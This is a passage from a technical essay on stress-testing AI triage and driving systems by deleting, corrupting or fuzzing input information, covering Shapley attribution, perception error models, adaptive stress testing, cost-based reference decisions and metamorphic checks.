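The best score depends on what the tester wants to know. If the tester is worried about a failed pulse sensor, one-at-a-time removal correctly shows that losing the pulse alone would not change the decision for the START casualty. The Shapley value shows that the system does use the pulse, which matters when smoke or noise also makes the breathing rate unavailable. Neither score measures whether a decision was right. A cautious system that chose red whenever a breathing rate or pulse was missing would score zero for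 both findings on every measure here, since no removal would change its decision.

Exact Shapley values need a run for every combination of findings. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (2022) describes this as switching each finding on or off, which makes 2ⁿ combinations for n findings. With 20 findings, that is about a million runs, while sampling 50 random orders would take at most 952. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) mentions other shortcuts that run the model on a sample of ablated texts and fit a simpler formula to the results. In *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which concerns choosing passages for a language model to read, removing passages one at a time was less accurate but reasonable when computing power was limited.

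For a short triage scenario, it may be enough to remove each finding on its own and each pair of findings. That would catch the START casualty, but it would miss a casualty who also failed to obey commands, because she would have three signs, each enough to make her red.

### Three ways of expressing absence

Once the tester has chosen a finding to remove, something has to go in its place, even if that is only a gap. The casualty's breathing rate could disappear in three ways:

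- Silent deletion: the line about breathing is simply gone.
- Stated absence: "Breathing rate: not measured."
- A normal value: "Breathing rate: 16."

The third method puts a false statement in the scenario, and the decision-maker has no way to detect it. Testers still use it, partly because some programs need a number in every field. It is also common in medicine. The score for trauma patients in *Prediction of risk of death in severely injured patients* treats a missing value as normal unless other data suggest otherwise. A programmer can also do this by accident. *Mind the Missing* (2025) explains that if software has rescaled each measurement so that its average is zero, filling a gap with zero assigns the average patient's value.

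A more careful version replaces the removed value with many plausible values in turn and averages the results. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) describes drawing these values from the whole population. If three casualties in ten breathe more than 30 times a minute, about three draws in ten will be over START's cut-off. But this casualty has no pulse at the wrist, which makes fast breathing more likely, so it would be better to draw from other casualties with no wrist pulse. Covert and colleagues argue that only drawing values in light of everything else in the record is consistent with the rules of probability. This method needs data on enough similar casualties and a separate run for each draw.

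Filling in missing vital signs can change a patient's score even when the estimates are good. *Missing data imputation techniques for wireless continuous vital signs monitoring* simulated gaps in sensor readings and filled them by several methods, such as repeating the last value. This changed a patient's early warning points for breathing rate in 2–7% of simulations and for oxygen saturation in 2–8%, with increases about as common as decreases. Those patients had earlier readings to base the estimates on, unlike a casualty whom nobody has measured yet.

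*Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2025) compared silent deletion with stated absence. Language models were given the laboratory results of 500 patients in a coronary care unit and asked for the probability that each would die in hospital. One version left out the tests that nobody had done, and another listed them as "Not measured". A third added an explanation of what the gaps meant, for instance that doctors may skip a test because the patient is stable. The table gives the log loss, a penalty that grows when a model is confident and wrong. A model that answered 50% every time would score 0.693.

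| Size of Qwen-3 model (billions of parameters) | Silent deletion | "Not measured" | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.069 | 1.047 | 0.836 |
| 8 | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.507 |
| 14 | 0.533 | 0.534 | 0.426 |
| 32 | 0.595 | 0.572 | 0.489 |

The words "Not measured" made almost no difference on average, but they often mattered for individual patients, improving some predictions and worsening others. A tester who compared only the averages would therefore wrongly conclude that the wording doesn't matter, and two testers who chose different wordings could disagree about which patients a system handles badly.

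The explanation helped every model, but it was true of that hospital unit, where doctors order more tests when they are worried. At a disaster scene, a model given the same explanation would treat the empty record of a casualty under rubble as a good sign. When Kobayashi and colleagues told the models only to work out what the gaps might mean, the two smaller models improved and the two larger ones got worse.

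Vera Zúñiga compared treating missing facts as normal with marking them as unknown. A language model extracted the facts from each synthetic note, and ordinary code then calculated a risk category. When the code treated missing facts as normal, 91.2% of the categories were right and 8.5% were too low. When it kept them as unknown and asked a simulated doctor for any fact that could change the category, 99.4% were right and 0.1% were too low. Part of the improvement comes from the doctor's answers, since the version that assumed normal values asked far fewer questions. Because the code made the decision, the experiment doesn't show how a language model would respond to a false normal value, such as a rate of 16 when the true rate was 34.

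Neither experiment compares all three ways of removing information on the same patients, and neither has a language model assign a triage level. Until an experiment does both, the safest choice is to remove information the way it will be missing when the real system is used. A hospital form may have a box for "not measured". Silent deletion is the right choice for imitating a patient typing into a chatbot, who leaves things out without saying so, often because nobody asked, as *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out.

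### Whether ablated scenarios are realistic

One objection is that an ablated scenario may be unlike anything the system was built for. If a developer trained a model on complete records and a tester gives it a paragraph missing four fifths of its sentences, the model may answer strangely because the text is unusual, not because it depends on the missing facts.

Shapley values are especially open to this objection because they include every combination of findings. When S is empty, the decision-maker sees only the finding being scored, which is rare in real reports. The formula gives this case a weight of 1/n, so with nine findings, it gets a ninth of the weight in the breathing rate's score.

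One argument for removing information is that real records are often incomplete. Vera Zúñiga examined 584 published case reports and found that only 52% contained enough information to determine the patient's risk category. The share was 90% for a score that helps rule out a clot in the lung and 13% for a chest pain score. But case reports are written for other doctors, so an author may leave out a normal finding that a triage nurse would have recorded.

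Trauma records look more complete. In *Enhancing geriatric trauma mortality prediction*, 20% of older patients had missing data, but the most common gap was body mass index, at 12.4%. Breathing rate was missing for 3.7% and heart rate for 2.6%. Removing one vital sign in a test therefore reproduces an uncommon but real gap in these records, while removing most of the record bears little resemblance to them. Chiron's disaster-scene robots, however, left most findings blank, so a scenario with more than half of the findings missing would be ordinary for a system that relied on those robots.

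How much information to remove therefore depends on where the system will be used. Even if the rate of removal is right, the pattern of gaps may be wrong. Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not recreate the kinds of gaps that would have been in a language model's training data, so they could not tell which kinds the model can handle.

Removing information can make a scenario read oddly, and a tester can check whether that is why the AI's decision changed. The tester deletes the breathing rate from one copy of the scenario. From another copy, the tester deletes a sentence of about the same length that is irrelevant to triage, such as one about the weather. If the decision changes as often in both copies, the missing breathing rate probably isn't the cause.

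## How is information in a scenario corrupted?

A tester can also keep every finding in a scenario but make some of them wrong, contradictory or hard to read. An operator is a rule for doing this, such as "add a random error to the breathing rate". The table applies eight operators to casualties who cannot walk. Any sign missing from a line is normal. The last column gives the START colour before and after the corruption, for a system that accepts the text as written.

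| Operator | Before | After | START colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric noise | Breathing rate: 34 | Breathing rate: 29 | Red to yellow |
| Wrong unit | Breaths: 8 in 15 seconds | Breaths: 8 a minute | Red to yellow |
| Reversed negation | He does not squeeze my hand when asked | He does squeeze my hand when asked | Red to yellow |
| Stale reading | Breathing rate at 14:20: 34 | Breathing rate at 14:10: 26 | Red to yellow |
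| Swapped casualties | Anna's breathing rate: 34. Ben's: 18 | Anna's breathing rate: 18. Ben's: 34 | Anna red to yellow, Ben yellow to red |
| Contradictory report | Medic: breathing rate 34 | Medic: breathing rate 34. Drone: 22 | Red to undecided |
| Irrelevant detail | Breathing rate: 34 | Breathing rate: 34. Her brother is waiting by the gate | Stays red |
| Changed wording | She is breathing 34 times a minute | shes breathing rly fast, counted 34 in a min | Stays red |

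Noise, a wrong unit, a reversed negation, a stale reading and a swap all change the reported facts. A system that applies START correctly to such a report will give the casualty the wrong colour, so the test measures how much harm the corrupted report causes. An irrelevant detail or a change of wording does not change the medical facts, so a changed decision is an error by the system. START has no rule for two conflicting readings, so a tester needs to justify separately which answer counts as correct.

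Changes of wording can go beyond bad spelling. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) describes altering the patient's gender, changing the style of the language, and turning a case description into a conversation or a clinical summary. Clinicians and language models answered the same questions, so their answers can show whether an alteration that sways a model also sways people. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) makes a similar comparison with changes of gender and tone. It suggests that language models may add to clinicians' workload rather than reduce it, and that altered text makes this worse. A doctor may learn something about the patient from a frightened tone, however, so a tester can't assume that changing the tone leaves the facts unchanged.

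### How noise moves a casualty across a cut-off

Suppose a medic's count of breaths is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 breaths a minute. This figure is only illustrative, although it is also the effect of miscounting one breath in 15 seconds. The casualty cannot walk and her other signs are normal, so START makes her red if her rate is above 30 and yellow otherwise. If the errors follow a normal distribution and Z is a standard normal variable, then

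- for a true rate of 28, P(reading above 30) = P(Z > (30 − 28)/4) = P(Z > 0.5) ≈ 31%
- for a true rate of 34, P(reading 30 or below) = P(Z ≤ (30 − 34)/4) = P(Z ≤ −1) ≈ 16%

The casualty breathing 28 times a minute should be yellow, but noise leads to over-triage about three times in ten. The one breathing 34 times a minute should be red, but noise leads to under-triage about one time in six.

The result depends heavily on how close the true rate is to the cut-off. For someone breathing 18 times a minute, the reading would exceed 30 only about once in 740 counts. A tester who adds noise only to cases with clear-cut numbers will therefore see almost no effect.

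The average error also matters. Medics who count by eye may miss breaths more often than they count extra ones. If the average reading is 2 breaths per minute too low, with the same standard deviation, the chance of over-triage for the casualty breathing 28 times a minute falls from 31% to 16%, and the chance of under-triage for the one breathing 34 times rises from 16% to 31%. A test with errors centred on zero would therefore find only about half of the under-triage in this case.

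A normal distribution also makes large errors very rare. With a standard deviation of 4, a true rate of 34 would be recorded as 18 or below about 3 times in 100,000. But if Anna and Ben are lying side by side and someone swaps their records, 34 becomes 18. Such swaps may well happen more often than that, so a separate swap operator represents them better than increasing the noise does.

### Perception error models

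The noisy count is a very simple perception error model, which takes the true state and produces an observed state with the kinds of error that real sensors or observers make. *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) proposed the approach for self-driving cars. A driving simulator holds the exact position of every pedestrian, but a car's software normally has to estimate it from cameras and other sensors. Simulating those sensors realistically takes a lot of computing power. A perception error model replaces the simulated sensors, linking the simulated world to the part of the software that decides how to drive.

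Let W be the true state, S the sensors, P the software that interprets their signals and E the perception error. The observed state is

P(S(W)) = W + E

and the car's response R depends on the observed state through its driving policy DP:

R = DP(W + E)

A perception error model (PEM) is any function that approximates the sensors and the interpreting software together:

PEM(W) ≈ P(S(W))

The plus sign is shorthand, because E can include a missing object. Piazzoni and colleagues list four kinds of error: the car misses an object, perceives one that isn't there, misclassifies an object, or gets a measurement such as its position wrong. In triage, these could be a missed wound, a reported wound that doesn't exist, a burn reported as bleeding, and a miscounted breathing rate.

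The tests used Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, with at least 30 simulated runs for each set-up. In one scenario, the car followed another vehicle to a red light, and the model intermittently removed that vehicle from the car's view. The car avoided crashes more often as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more, and the car could cope with a low detection rate if each gap was short.

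A two-state Markov chain can imitate gaps like these. Suppose that in each second a working sensor has probability a of losing its signal, and a sensor without a signal has probability b of recovering it. Then

share of time without a signal = a / (a + b)

average length of a gap = 1 / b seconds

If a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, a casualty's monitor shows nothing 20% of the time, in gaps that average 5 seconds. If a = 0.0005 and b = 0.002, the share is still 20%, but the average gap lasts more than eight minutes. A tester who deletes 20% of the readings at random imitates the first monitor much more closely than the second.

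Brief gaps were more dangerous when a pedestrian crossed the road. The car detected him in every frame but sometimes lost track of him and treated him as a new object. It then couldn't calculate his speed, so it didn't predict that he would walk into its path. The car failed to brake when the chance of losing track approached one in two. The scenario imitated a fatal accident in March 2018. A triage system could fail in the same way if a casualty kept getting a new identity number, because it would lose the trend in her heart rate even though each reading was correct.

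The error model can also rule out perception as the cause of a failure. With a pedestrian standing in the middle of the road, the car failed even when the positions it received had little or no error, so the weakness was in the driving policy.

Piazzoni and colleagues wrote these first models by hand. In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) learned one from data instead. They ran Apollo's perception software on 20-second recordings of 1,000 real drives and compared its output with human labels of the objects present. They grouped objects by their zone around the car and by how much of each was visible. For each combination of zone and visibility, they estimated a Markov chain for detection and a normal distribution for errors in distance and angle.

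They then simulated a car with only a camera, a car with only lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and a car with camera, lidar and radar, 500 times in each of three scenarios. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the camera-only car came within a metre of him in 99.2% of runs, while the other two cars never did. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other models, but it failed because it put him in the wrong place. Comparing detection rates would have missed this error.

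An error model is valid if the system behaves the same with it as with the real sensors. Proving this takes physical tests, so Piazzoni and colleagues suggest checking instead that the simulated errors match the real ones in size and distribution, which they consider easier but less effective. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) surveys earlier work and reports a stronger claim from research on automatic emergency braking, that photorealistic simulation may be unnecessary if the error model captures the main characteristics and probabilities of the real errors.

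*CoPEM* (2022) adapts the idea to cooperative perception, and *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) applies it to a boat that collects floating waste, adding errors to the position of each target in the camera image and to the camera's tilt. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to produce the errors for a whole street scene at once. Earlier models treated each object separately, so they couldn't reproduce errors that affect a group of parked cars together, or a single car that the software reports twice. Triage tests also need errors that affect several findings together, since those findings can depend on one camera.

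The results from Chiron's robots could supply a rough error model for severe bleeding. The model would leave the field blank with probability 0.4, give the true answer with probability 0.3 and the opposite answer with probability 0.3. Chiron's 20 casualties are too few to show whether errors were more common for some injuries or in some positions. The driving models get that detail from 1,000 recordings.

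### The fuzzing loop

The eight operators, each used or not, give 255 altered versions of one scenario even before the tester has chosen how large each alteration should be. A fuzzer explores this space automatically:

1. Start with a pool of seed scenarios whose correct acuity levels are known.
2. Pick a scenario from the pool and alter it with one or more operators.
3. Check that the altered version could arise in practice. If it couldn't, discard it and go back to step 2.
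4. Run the decision-maker on the altered version several times.
5. Score the decisions, for example by the share of runs that under-triage the casualty.
6. Save the version if it is a failure. Add it to the pool if it is informative, which means that it scored worse than the scenario it came from or produced a new kind of mistake.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until the budget runs out.
8. Reduce each failure to its smallest change. Undo the alterations one at a time, and restore one only if the failure disappears without it.

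For step 8, suppose a system wrongly gives yellow to the casualty breathing 34 times a minute after the fuzzer has made three changes. It wrote "thirty-four" in words, raised her heart rate from 104 to 110, which START doesn't use, and added that her brother is waiting by the gate. The tester restores the digits and then the heart rate, and the answer stays yellow both times. When the tester deletes the remark about the brother, the answer returns to red, so that remark was enough to cause the failure. This procedure finds one sufficient cause and may miss others. If the spelled-out number would also have caused the failure by itself, the tester wouldn't have discovered this, because the digits were restored while the remark was still there.

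*Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does something similar with self-driving cars. Its fuzzer, TrashFuzz, moves rubbish bins, benches, trees and other ordinary objects around beside a simulated road until the car breaks a traffic law. It caused the Apollo driving system to violate 15 of 24 laws. In most cases the car hesitated or failed to move off, but one harmless-looking arrangement of bins overloaded the perception system and made it mistake a red light for green.

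To decide which scenarios are informative, TrashFuzz measures how close the car came to breaking a law, not just whether it broke one. If the limit is 100 km/h and the car reaches 90, the score is 10, and a score of zero or less means a violation. The fuzzer moves each object in turn, finds which move changes the score most relative to the move's size, and builds the next scenario from that one. A single triage decision has no such margin, because there is nothing between red and yellow. But a language model's answers vary, so a tester can use the share of repeated runs that give the wrong colour. A change to the scenario that raises this share from 1 in 10 to 4 in 10 is worth following up, even though the most common answer is still right.

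Sun and colleagues also measured how often random alterations are plausible. They wrote 12 placement rules, based on Singapore's road and tree guidelines and on advice from waste companies, and tested 10,000 random scenarios for each number of objects. With one object, 56% of the scenarios obeyed every rule, compared with 32% for two objects and 1.6% for seven. If each object passed independently, the figure for seven would be about the same (0.56⁷, or 1.7%). TrashFuzz makes only changes that obey the rules, so all its scenarios are valid. It has no equivalent of step 8, and a tester who wants to know which of seven objects confused the car has to work it out afterwards.

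A bin in the middle of a road breaks the placement rules, but a triage report can be plausible even when it describes an impossible patient. Someone who is talking cannot have a breathing rate of 0, yet a loose sensor can easily produce that reading. The patient's true state therefore has to be medically possible, while the observed state only has to be one that people or equipment could produce.

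*MedFuzz* (2024) uses one language model to rewrite medical exam questions, for instance by changing the patient's characteristics, so that another model gets them wrong but a human expert would still get them right. Requiring that an expert could still answer correctly rules out some unfair changes, but the method relies on the attacking model to judge what would confuse an expert.

### Adaptive stress testing

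A fuzzer may need thousands of runs, and each run of a language model costs money. Adaptive stress testing uses the results so far to decide what to try next. Engineers had already used it to test systems that prevent aircraft collisions. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models that drive a simulated car.

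The model reads a description of the road and chooses one of five actions: merge left, merge right, stay as it is, accelerate or decelerate. The testers freeze the traffic at one moment and change only the description and instructions. They can remove up to three of the four types of sensor data (the vehicles' positions, speeds, accelerations and lanes), which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations. They can also add noise, shuffle the order of the details, remove worked examples from the instructions, and ask for a conservative or an aggressive style. These four changes have two settings each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Each moment therefore has 15 × 16 = 240 versions.

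The testers run each version five times and score it by how much the five answers disagree. One of their scores is normalised Shannon entropy,

H = −(1 / ln 5) × Σ (C/5) ln (C/5)

where C is the number of times the model chose an action, and the sum runs over the actions it chose at least once. Five identical answers score 0 and five different ones score 1. A three-to-two split scores about 0.4. Another score uses the simulator's own rating of the actions, which is low for slow driving and collisions.

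The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play board games. The root of the tree is the frozen moment, and each branch adds one alteration to those before it. The program follows a branch, records how much each alteration raised the score, and returns more often to branches that raised the score more, while still trying new ones. It stores the answers for every version it has tested so that it doesn't have to repeat the five runs.

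Testing all 240 versions of each of 20 moments five times would take 24,000 runs, which the researchers priced at about $95 with Anthropic's Sonnet 4 in September 2025. They compared a full search with two searches that covered 60 versions per moment, one of which allowed longer chains of alterations. For searches guided by entropy, the table shows the average share of tested versions that produced at least three different actions in five runs.

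| Model | Full search | 60 versions, long chains | 60 versions, short chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Dolphin 3.0 (8 billion) | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion) | 24% | 18% | 27% |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the partial searches are efficient. The searches give a fair estimate of how unstable each model is with a quarter of the work, but 60 versions picked at random would probably have given about the same shares. A search that was good at finding instability should have found a higher share than the full search did, and only some of the partial searches did so, by a few points. The models were also small, and the researchers used a setting that makes answers vary, so some of the disagreement would have occurred without any alteration.

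Shuffling the order of the facts drastically changed the models' actions, although the traffic stayed the same. The effect of one alteration also depended on the others, so testing them one at a time would miss these interactions. In one of Llama's scenarios, removing the lanes raised a related disagreement score from 0 to 0.94 in one version and lowered it from 0.87 to 0 in another.

A decision can be unsafe even when repeated runs agree on it. In the same scenario, Llama chose to accelerate in all five runs when the description lacked positions, accelerations and lanes, contained noise and specified an aggressive style. It chose to decelerate in all five when the description specified a conservative style and included all the sensor data in shuffled order. Both versions score 0. A triage system that assigned yellow in all five runs to a casualty with no recorded breathing rate or pulse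 would look equally consistent.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried the method on Qwen in two other simulations, in less depth. When controlling a robot in a crowd, Qwen sometimes moved away from its goal, moved towards other people or exceeded its speed limit. When piloting a lunar lander, it did consistently badly in one scenario when it had no position data. The method would carry over to triage fairly directly. A casualty would replace the frozen traffic, and pulse, breathing and response to commands would replace the vehicle data. Someone would have to write the program that produces the altered descriptions, a task the researchers found time-consuming and had to repeat for each simulation.

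### Typical errors and worst-case errors

Average-case sampling estimates how often a system will go wrong by drawing errors from a perception error model at their real-world rates. Worst-case search looks for the most damaging error within some limit, to find out whether an error of that size can make the system go wrong and, if so, which one. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) draws a similar distinction between adversarial vulnerability and natural robustness, meaning stability when the input varies harmlessly.

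Hanselmann and colleagues used the same error model to imitate an object detector's typical errors and to search for errors that would cause a collision. With the imitated errors, a planner's intended path led to a collision in 3.36% of street scenes, close to the 3.20% with the real detector. The search adjusted hidden numbers that control the pattern of errors. When it had to keep them within one, two or three standard deviations of their typical values, the collision rate rose to 4.47%, 5.27% and 6.20% respectively. The errors that caused these collisions were no larger overall than the real errors of a comparison detector, so the search had found harmful combinations of errors rather than implausibly large ones.

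The 6.20% is the share of scenes in which the search found at least one error within the limit that led to a collision. Such an error might occur very rarely on the road, so the figure is not an estimate of how often the car would collide.

Search and sampling can give very different results for a noisy breathing count. Suppose the search can change a rate by up to 4 breaths a minute. For the casualty breathing 34 times a minute, it finds a reading of 30, which makes her yellow, and records a failure. With random noise that has a standard deviation of 4, sampling gives that failure a 16% chance. For someone breathing 35 times a minute, the lowest reading the search can try is 31, so it finds no failure. Yet with the same noise she would be under-triaged about 11% of the time, because some errors are larger than 4 breaths.

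Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures. If one report in 10,000 contains an error that kills someone, a tester needs about 30,000 random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. A search may find the error in a few hundred runs, but its results don't show how rare the error is, because the search selects cases for being bad. The tester can then use the error model or field records to estimate how often the error occurs. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest partly accounting for rarity during the search, by lowering the score of any alteration that imitates an unlikely sensor failure.

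## What is the right decision once the information has changed?

Suppose a casualty cannot walk, has a pulse at the wrist, obeys commands and breathes 24 times a minute. START classifies her as yellow. A tester deletes the breathing rate, and the system now tags her red. The change could be a failure or a sensible response to knowing less about her. To tell which, the tester needs to know which decision counts as correct for the shortened description (the reference decision), because the original answer key covers only the full one.

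### Two reference decisions

The true-state reference is the right decision for the casualty's actual condition. Deleting a line of text doesn't change how fast she breathes, so this reference stays yellow. The observed-state reference is the decision a competent decision-maker would make with only the altered description. It may be red if enough casualties who fit that description breathe more than 30 times a minute.

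| Change to the description | True-state reference | Observed-state reference |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate of 24 deleted | Yellow | Red, if fast breathing is likely enough |
| Breathing rate of 34 reported as 28 | Red | Yellow |
| Breathing rate of 34 kept, remark about her brother added | Red | Red |

If a system tags the miscounted casualty yellow, the decision is an error under the true-state reference, which would help someone decide whether medics should count for longer. The same decision is correct under the observed-state reference, so the developer can see that changing the software wouldn't help this casualty. The observed-state answer would be different if the description also included gasping, because a competent decision-maker would then doubt the count of 28.

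The altered text doesn't always determine the patient's true state. For example, suppose a fuzzer changes the capillary refill of the 19-year-old with the deformed ankle from good to four seconds. The true-state reference is red if the tester means this as a new patient with poor circulation, but yellow if the tester means it as a false report about the same patient. The system reads the same words in both cases, and the observed-state reference is red for both. A tester who scores against the true state therefore has to record, for every alteration, whether the patient changed or only the report did.

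### What a missing reading costs

The observed-state reference for a missing reading depends on how likely each condition is and how bad each error would be. Let p be the probability that the casualty should be "Immediate" (red), given everything the description still contains. Let under-triage cost 10, over-triage cost 1 and a correct decision cost nothing. These numbers express a judgement about harm, and someone has to make it. Then

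expected cost of "Delayed" = 10p

expected cost of "Immediate" = 1 − p

"Immediate" has the lower expected loss when 10p > 1 − p, that is, when p is above 1/11, or about 9%. In general, the threshold is the loss from over-triage divided by the sum of the losses from over-triage and under-triage.

Now suppose one in five casualties with her other findings breathes more than 30 times a minute, so p = 0.2. Tagging her "Delayed" has an expected loss of 10 × 0.2 = 2.0, compared with 0.8 for "Immediate". "Immediate" is therefore the right tag, even though the full record would make her "Delayed".

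Scoring by accuracy can hide this completely. Suppose 100 such casualties all have the breathing rate missing, and 20 of them should be red. System A tags all 100 yellow. Judged against the true state, it is 80% accurate, and its errors carry a penalty of 20 × 10 = 200. System B tags all 100 red. It is only 20% accurate, but its errors carry a penalty of 80, so it does less than half as much harm as A. No system could get the penalty below 80 by choosing colours, because nothing in the descriptions separates the 20 from the others. The missing reading therefore accounts for 80 of A's 200 penalty points, and the way A handles it accounts for the other 120.

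The true-state reference is therefore still useful over a large set of cases, if the tester adds up the harm from wrong decisions instead of counting right answers, and deletes readings in a realistic pattern. It is misleading for a single case, where A's yellow tag may look like good judgement when it was luck.

The right answer in this example depends heavily on the penalties for each kind of error. If 100 red-tagged patients need the same two surgeons, each unnecessary red tag does more damage than it would in a quiet hospital. Raising the over-triage penalty from 1 to 5 raises the threshold to 1/3. "Immediate" then has an expected penalty of 4.0 against 2.0 for "Delayed", so yellow becomes the right answer for the same description. A tester has to state the penalties, or at least say how scarce treatment is, before calling either colour an error.

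The system may also be able to ask someone to count again. A perfect count would reduce the expected loss from 0.8 to zero, so it is worth having if the delay adds less than 0.8. Suppose instead that the medic correctly judges whether the rate is above 30 in 90% of cases, both when it is and when it isn't. The system would then follow the count, and 2% of all such casualties would be under-triaged and 8% over-triaged. The expected loss would be 0.02 × 10 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.28, so the count would reduce it by 0.8 − 0.28 = 0.52.

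If the medic is right only 70% of the time, his count can't change the decision. Even if he reports 30 or below, there is still a 9.7% chance (0.06/0.62) that she should be red, which is just over the threshold. The system should therefore tag her red without waiting for the count. A test that accepts only colours as answers can't show whether a system would wait for a count only when it is worth the delay. To measure that, the tester has to offer "count the breaths again" as an answer and penalise the time it takes.

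### Checks that need no answer key

Nobody can work out these probabilities by hand for thousands of fuzzed scenarios. Software testers call this the oracle problem, because they can run a program on any input but often don't know what the right output is. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) explains that metamorphic testing avoids the problem by comparing the outputs for related inputs, so the tester needs to know only how those outputs should be related.

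*Beyond Accuracy* (2020) adapted the idea to language software in two kinds of test. In an invariance test, the tester changes something that shouldn't matter and expects the same answer. In a directional expectation test, the tester changes something that should matter and expects the answer to move a certain way. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, write such checks for programs that predict a patient's risk. If f(x) is the predicted risk for record x, and x′ is the altered record, then

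invariance: |f(x′) − f(x)| < ε

one direction only: f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε

where ε is a small tolerance, 0.05 for invariance and 0.01 for direction. Their catalogue has 12 checks for intensive care. For example, a 5-point fall in oxygen saturation must not lower the predicted risk of deterioration, and a change to the patient's recorded race must not change the predicted risk of sepsis. A triage tester can replace the risk with the acuity level and drop the tolerance.

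The checks themselves can be wrong, and Wu and colleagues plan to have intensive care physicians review theirs but haven't done so yet. In a small pilot that illustrates the danger, they trained three simple models on heart disease records and applied five checks to 61 test patients. One check required that greater ST depression, a sign of strain on an electrocardiogram, not lower the predicted risk. All three models failed this check for 77–87% of patients.

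The models may not be at fault. Wu and colleagues count 54.5% of the patients as having heart disease, but in the original data about 54% did not have it. If someone reversed the labels, the models were predicting health, and they were right to lower the prediction when the electrocardiogram got worse. A directional check is a good way to catch a mistake like that, but a tester can't tell from a high violation rate whether the problem is in the model, the data or the check.

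Another of the five checks required the prediction to stay the same when the patient's sex was swapped, and the models failed it for 28–87% of patients. But men and women of the same age differ in their risk of heart disease, so some of these changes may have been correct.

Wu and colleagues also deliberately introduced a fault by reversing the sign of every blood pressure reading. The violation rate on their blood pressure check fell from 31–67% to zero, which they present as a sign that the method detects the fault. The rate fell because a filter had rejected all 61 patients as physically impossible, leaving none to test. A simple check for negative blood pressures would have found the same fault.

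START breaks one of the most natural directional checks, that a worse finding must never lower the urgency. A casualty who doesn't breathe even after the airway is opened is in a worse state than one who then starts breathing, but is tagged black instead of red.

Deleting a finding needs a separate version of the check. If a normal breathing rate is removed, the casualty is more likely than before to need urgent care, so the system shouldn't choose a less urgent level, and if an alarming rate is removed, it shouldn't choose a more urgent one. The exception is where nurses skip measuring the rate only for patients who are plainly well, because a missing rate there may be more reassuring than a borderline one.

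Even correct checks can't show that a decision is right. A system that tags everyone red passes all of them. A system that keeps a casualty yellow when her breathing rate rises from 24 to 34 also passes, because her urgency didn't go down. The tester can require her urgency to go up only by knowing that the cut-off is 30 and that she started below it, which amounts to having an answer key.

### Asking clinicians again

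The most direct way to get an observed-state reference is to show the altered description to clinicians who haven't seen the original. *The MedPerturb Dataset* did this for 800 descriptions, including both original and altered versions of each case. The labellers were 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians. For each description, three students answered each of three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, and needed a test or other resource. No student saw two versions of the same case, because someone who remembered the original could fill in what the altered one left out.

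The results for summaries show why fresh labels matter. GPT-4 played both doctor and patient in a conversation based on each case, then summarised the patient's replies. The students recommended more care at home and fewer resources for these conversations and summaries than for the original cases, while the language models' recommendations hardly changed. The conversations may have left out or played down something important. If so, the students responded to the change and the models didn't, even though the models look more robust than the students when judged by the original labels.

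The labels are also noisy. The students' agreement, corrected for chance, was between 0.2 and 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the summaries it was about 0.2 or lower. Some of the disagreement may reflect inexperience, although experienced nurses often disagree about the ESI too.

Noise of this kind can look like a change in the right answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each labeller independently picks the better of two answers 80% of the time. The majority of a panel of three will then pick it about 90% of the time, and two such panels labelling the same description will disagree about 19% of the time. A tester who gave the original to one panel and an altered version to the other would see at least that much change even if the alteration were trivial. The tester can measure how much of the change is noise by having two panels label the original.

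Cost is the other limit. The students took about five minutes per description and earned $60 an hour, so three readings of all 800 cost about $12,000. A fuzzer can produce that many descriptions in minutes, so testers can afford fresh labels for a sample and for the failures a search has already found, but not for every version.

### When experts disagree

Sometimes clinicians disagree because they value outcomes differently, and more labels won't settle it. Suppose one experienced medic thinks under-triage is ten times as bad as over-triage, and another thinks it is three times as bad. They agree that a casualty breathing 24 times a minute is yellow. If her breathing rate is deleted, so that the probability that she is red is p = 0.2, the first medic tags her red because his threshold is 1/11, while the second tags her yellow because his is 1/4. Both are competent, and their disagreement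 showed only once the information was incomplete.

In cases like this the tester can ask whose decisions the system's decisions resemble. DARPA's In the Moment programme (ITM) does this with an alignment score from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (full alignment). Roughly as the call for proposals describes it, a small pool of trusted medics, perhaps three to five, answer the same probes independently. Their answers place each medic in a space whose axes are attributes, such as willingness to take risks, and the spread of medics across this space is the reference distribution. The system answers the probes too, and it scores well if its answers place it where the medics are concentrated and badly if they place it at the edges.

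The medics don't have to agree, but their disagreement makes the score harder to define. If half of them avoid risk and half accept it, the average represents none of them. DARPA asked bidders to explain how their score would handle several clusters of medics. It set the goal of matching the largest cluster in the first phase and a single medic in the second.

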